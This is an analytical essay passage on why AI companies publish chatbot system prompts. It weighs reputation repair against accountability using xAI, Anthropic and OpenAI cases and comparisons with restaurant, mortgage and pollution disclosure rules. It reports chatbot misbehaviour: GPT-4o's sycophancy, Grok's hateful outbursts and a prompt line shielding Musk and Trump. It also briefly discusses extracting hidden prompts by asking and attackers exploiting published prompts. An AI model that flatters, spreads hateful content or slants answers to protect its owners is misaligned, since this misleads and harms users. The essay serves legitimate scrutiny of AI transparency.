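Skeptics can point first to the timing. xAI promised to publish its prompts the day after Grok's outburst about South Africa. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that xAI's July 2025 apology included a promise to publish the @grok bot's new prompt. OpenAI made its promises four days after it began withdrawing the sycophantic GPT-4o.

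A promise made after a regression earns praise before the company has done any of the work. Platformer immediately welcomed xAI's plan, though it had doubts about whether the company would stick to it. When OpenAI promised to announce its updates, Willison (2025) was pleased that "we are finally going to get release notes". Later routine entries are unlikely to earn praise, even though they require most of the effort.

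Prompts are also easy to disclose, because the text already exists and posting it takes minutes. A safety framework takes far more work. The Platformer column that covered xAI's promise to publish prompts also noted that the company had just missed its own deadline for a final framework.

A company can also stop publishing without penalty. ITPro quotes an open letter by current and former AI company employees, who wrote that companies had weak obligations to share safety information with governments "and none with civil society". They did not think all the companies would share it voluntarily. Governments have since added obligations, but none would have required xAI to keep its repository up to date.

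The most serious charge is that publishing prompts draws attention away from training. After Grok praised Hitler, xAI blamed faulty instructions rather than the underlying model, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* points out. Three days earlier, Musk had said that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts", which sounds more like a weakness in the model. Ian Bicking's objection that such a prompt edit would not have made other companies' models behave this way also suggests a problem with the model.

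In Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*, a commentator named Messing says it is hard to be sure of the cause without knowing what Grok was trained on. Engadget adds that training data would not explain how Grok changed so much after a single update. But a skeptic can accept that a prompt set off the behavior and still object that xAI disclosed only the prompt.

This charge applies much less to OpenAI, which devoted much of its postmortem to training and blamed its own reward signals. In the same month, it opened a website for its safety test results and, Platformer reports, pledged to publish them more regularly.

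### The favorable case

Defenders of publication can accept that companies care about their reputations and still argue that the published text is useful. They can point to February 2025, when users found the instruction in the prompt that protected Musk and Trump, and xAI withdrew it. "If you ask me, the system is working as it should," Igor Babuschkin said, according to Fortune. He was defending his own company, but the users' discovery did lead to a fix.

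Published text also leaves a record that outlasts the scandal. Anyone can see that xAI last updated its repository in November 2025, and lawyers have quoted the repository's contents in court. Much of the skeptics' evidence against xAI exists only because the company published something.

The record is especially useful when a company tells its chatbot how to discuss the company itself. In June 2026, Anthropic suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for more than two weeks because of US government export controls. Willison found a notice about this in Opus 5's published prompt. Anthropic tells Claude to confirm the suspension, describe the export controls fairly, withhold its opinions and refer users to Anthropic's own statement for more detail. Some readers may find the last instruction self-serving, and they can judge it only because Anthropic published it.

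Publication also has everyday uses. Willison (2024) compared Claude's prompts to documentation that providers "never thought to publish elsewhere". In August 2025 he found that OpenAI's API was giving GPT-5 a hidden prompt containing the date. Another user extracted what looked like the rest, including a default setting for answer length. Willison wanted official documentation because developers need to know what the model receives besides their own instructions.

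Publication can damage a company's reputation by showing how much its staff control what a chatbot says. The writer Max Read, quoted in Platformer, argued that people should be as suspicious of an AI "we know how to control" as they are of a newspaper. A company that cared only about its reputation might prefer to let users believe that the model forms its own views.

### What other disclosure rules have achieved

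Research on older disclosure rules gives both sides some support. *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) describes an "action cycle". A company discloses information, and people notice it, understand it and change what they do. The company notices their response and improves. The cycle can fail at any step, and people who do respond may pursue a different goal from the one lawmakers intended.

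Fung and colleagues judged three of eight legally required US disclosure systems highly effective, three moderately effective and two ineffective. Voluntary publication by AI companies lacks that legal force, so it starts at a disadvantage. Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) later studied eighteen policies in *Full Disclosure* and found that the information was often incomplete, hard to understand or irrelevant to the people it was meant for.

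One of the best-known successes also began with a scandal. In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later the county voted to make restaurants post their health inspection results where customers could see them. Inspectors issued a card with an A for a score of 90 to 100, a B for 80 to 89 or a C for 70 to 79.

In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie compared inspection scores and revenue at 13,544 restaurants before and after the introduction of grade cards. Scores rose by 5.3% where display was mandatory. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not depend on its score. Under mandatory display, revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, but fell by 1% at those with a C. For an average restaurant, the gain from an A was worth nearly $15,000 a year.

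Some cities in the county were slower to adopt the rule, so restaurants there could choose whether to display their cards. Scores in those cities still rose by 3.9%. The rise looks encouraging for voluntary publication, though Jin and Leslie warn that owners may have been preparing for a mandatory rule. The restaurants also could not write their own cards, whereas AI companies decide what to publish and in what form.

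Jin and Leslie's most famous result, a 20% fall in hospital admissions for foodborne illness, is in serious doubt. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found that a large salmonella outbreak had struck Southern California before the cards arrived, and that illness then declined across the region. When they applied the original method to nearby counties that had not changed their grading, they found the same apparent benefit. In their reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion but acknowledged that the decline in Los Angeles was not statistically significant relative to the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the Los Angeles rule might have improved restaurants in neighboring counties too.

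Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the scores or revenue, so Jin and Leslie's study still shows that customers responded to the grades. But Jin and Leslie had used the hospital data to show that kitchens really became cleaner and that inspectors had not simply become more lenient. Without that result, their study is weaker evidence that the food became safer.

In *Reputational Incentives For Restaurant Hygiene* (2009), Jin and Leslie also tested how far reputation alone keeps restaurants clean. They found that chain restaurants had a reason to protect the chain's name, but franchised branches tended to rely on its reputation without doing their share to maintain it. Grade cards still improved hygiene significantly, and Jin and Leslie concluded that reputation "may be a poor substitute for full information".

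Mortgage reporting is probably a closer comparison for system prompts, because specialists are the main readers of both. US banks must report their lending by race, sex, income and neighborhood. According to Fung and colleagues, community groups used the figures to press banks to lend more fairly, and regulators considered them when banks asked to merge. The data had an effect because organized readers could use it and the government could penalize banks.

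Pollution reporting supports the skeptics' worry about training. Manufacturers had to disclose how many pounds of toxic chemicals they released, and many journalists treated pounds as a measure of danger. Some companies then reduced their totals by changing their estimates or switching to other chemicals, which were not always less toxic. If critics judge AI companies by their prompts, the companies may likewise improve the prompts without fixing the faults in training. But pollution reporting also supports the deterrence argument, because some manufacturers promised large cuts nearly a year before they first had to publish their figures.

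### What chatbot users lack

Los Angeles restaurants post hygiene grades at the door, so diners can compare an A with a B, but chatbot users have nothing similar. Anthropic publishes the full text of some prompts, xAI posted templates, and OpenAI describes selected changes in ordinary prose. Users can't tell from any of this which chatbot has become more sycophantic since last month.

Users also have to leave the chat to find a prompt page or release note, which they are unlikely to do unless they already suspect a change. Even if they find the prompt and it is in plain English, they may not be able to tell how it will affect the answers.

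Users can switch to another company's chatbot or sometimes choose an older model, but they can't restore the previous prompt or weights themselves. People who read @grok's replies in someone else's thread on X may not have chosen to use the chatbot at all.

Users can also punish a company for a change they dislike. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 and removed older models from ChatGPT, one angry Reddit post received 10,000 upvotes. Within days, chief executive Sam Altman promised to bring back GPT-4o and to show users which model was answering, as Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* recounts. Platformer argued that companies should offer transparency wherever they can't offer control. But these users were reacting to the loss of a familiar model, which they could notice without reading a prompt or release note.

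Without a simple grade, most users must rely on intermediaries such as Willison, reporters and the Future of Life Institute. Community groups played a similar role with mortgage data, but bank regulators acted on their findings, and no public agency does that here. Weil, Graham and Fung warn in *Targeting Transparency* (2013) that disclosure systems lose value if nobody keeps them up to date. The Future of Life Institute, which rates xAI, kept giving the company credit after it stopped updating its repository.

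### Testing the two explanations

If companies publish mainly to repair their reputation, we would expect them to publish when they need good publicity, leave out awkward text, neglect the record later and respond best to embarrassing findings. If they publish mainly to let outsiders hold them to account, we would expect them to publish in quiet periods too, say what they have left out, keep the record current and answer even findings that attract little attention.

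| Test | Reputation predicts | Accountability predicts | xAI | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | After a scandal, or to win customers | Before trouble as well as after it | After a scandal | Before any scandal, but useful against competitors | After a scandal |
| Completeness | Awkward parts missing | Gaps small or clearly stated | Lines blamed in July 2025 were missing | Tool instructions missing, and a notice about other versions took more than two years | No chat prompts, and some changes announced late |
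| Upkeep | Fades with attention | Continues | No updates seen after November 2025 | Continues after two years | Notes continue, but the lists of limitations stopped |
| Response to findings | Fast only when embarrassing | Steady, with reasons | Published fixes for Grok 4, but did not explain the lapse | Explained Claude Code's decline, but seldom explains prompt edits | Explained the goblins after they became a joke, but disclosed the o4-mini rollback unprompted |

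Timing is a weak test of motive, because a company that sincerely wanted to learn from a failure would also make promises just afterwards. Completeness is only slightly better, since companies may leave text out for security or commercial reasons. Upkeep is more informative because it requires work when few people are watching, and xAI and Anthropic differ most on it. Still, Anthropic's continued upkeep fits both explanations, since it has a reputational reason to continue if openness helps it attract customers.

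### Objections to publishing more

Even a company that wanted outside scrutiny might withhold its system prompts, for example because attackers could use them to find ways around the rules they contain. Vincenzo Ciancaglini of the security firm Trend Micro told ITPro that knowing a prompt could help with some attacks, but that many others don't depend on it and often begin by trying to make the model forget the prompt. Shaked Reiner of CyberArk Labs argued that attackers will get the prompts anyway, so publishing them mostly helps ordinary users.

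Reiner's argument is persuasive for the core prompt but less so for the rest. Leaked copies are often incomplete, and an official copy would save attackers from guessing which parts are real. But a company can withhold its detection rules and still publish its rules on tone, politics and flattery, which are more relevant to most regressions.

Companies may also fear that competitors will copy their work. Prompts are often thought of as a chatbot's "secret sauce", as Tech.co puts it, and they can be valuable. OpenAI built ChatGPT's study mode largely from written instructions. But secrecy gave OpenAI little protection, since Willison obtained what appeared to be those instructions just by asking, and got the same text with each approach he tried.

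Some companies already publish prompts for products that compete with each other. OpenAI's Codex and Mistral's coding tool Vibe are both open source, though Mistral keeps its chatbot's prompts private. Many prompt lines would also be of little use to a competitor because they correct one model's habits. OpenAI's rule against mentioning goblins, for example, would not help a company whose model never mentions them.

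False reassurance is a harder problem. Weil and colleagues warn that incomplete or outdated disclosures can mislead consumers and create new risks. In September 2026, a visitor to xAI's repository could easily have mistaken ten-month-old prompts for current ones. A reader may also take an unchanged published prompt as evidence that the chatbot hasn't changed.

An unchanged prompt can still help narrow down the cause of a problem. *No, Grok, No*, a post on Mowshowitz's blog, quotes an observer named Grace who noticed a slanted answer from Grok although its published prompts had not changed. Grace suspected the software that finds sources and passes them to the model. This was a sensible inference, but it depended on the published prompts being complete, and sometimes they were not.

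Companies could reduce this risk by dating each prompt, marking outdated ones and listing the parts they leave out. Anthropic partly did this by stating that its published prompt applies only to some chats. With a complete list of the omissions, Grace would have known which other parts of Grok to suspect.
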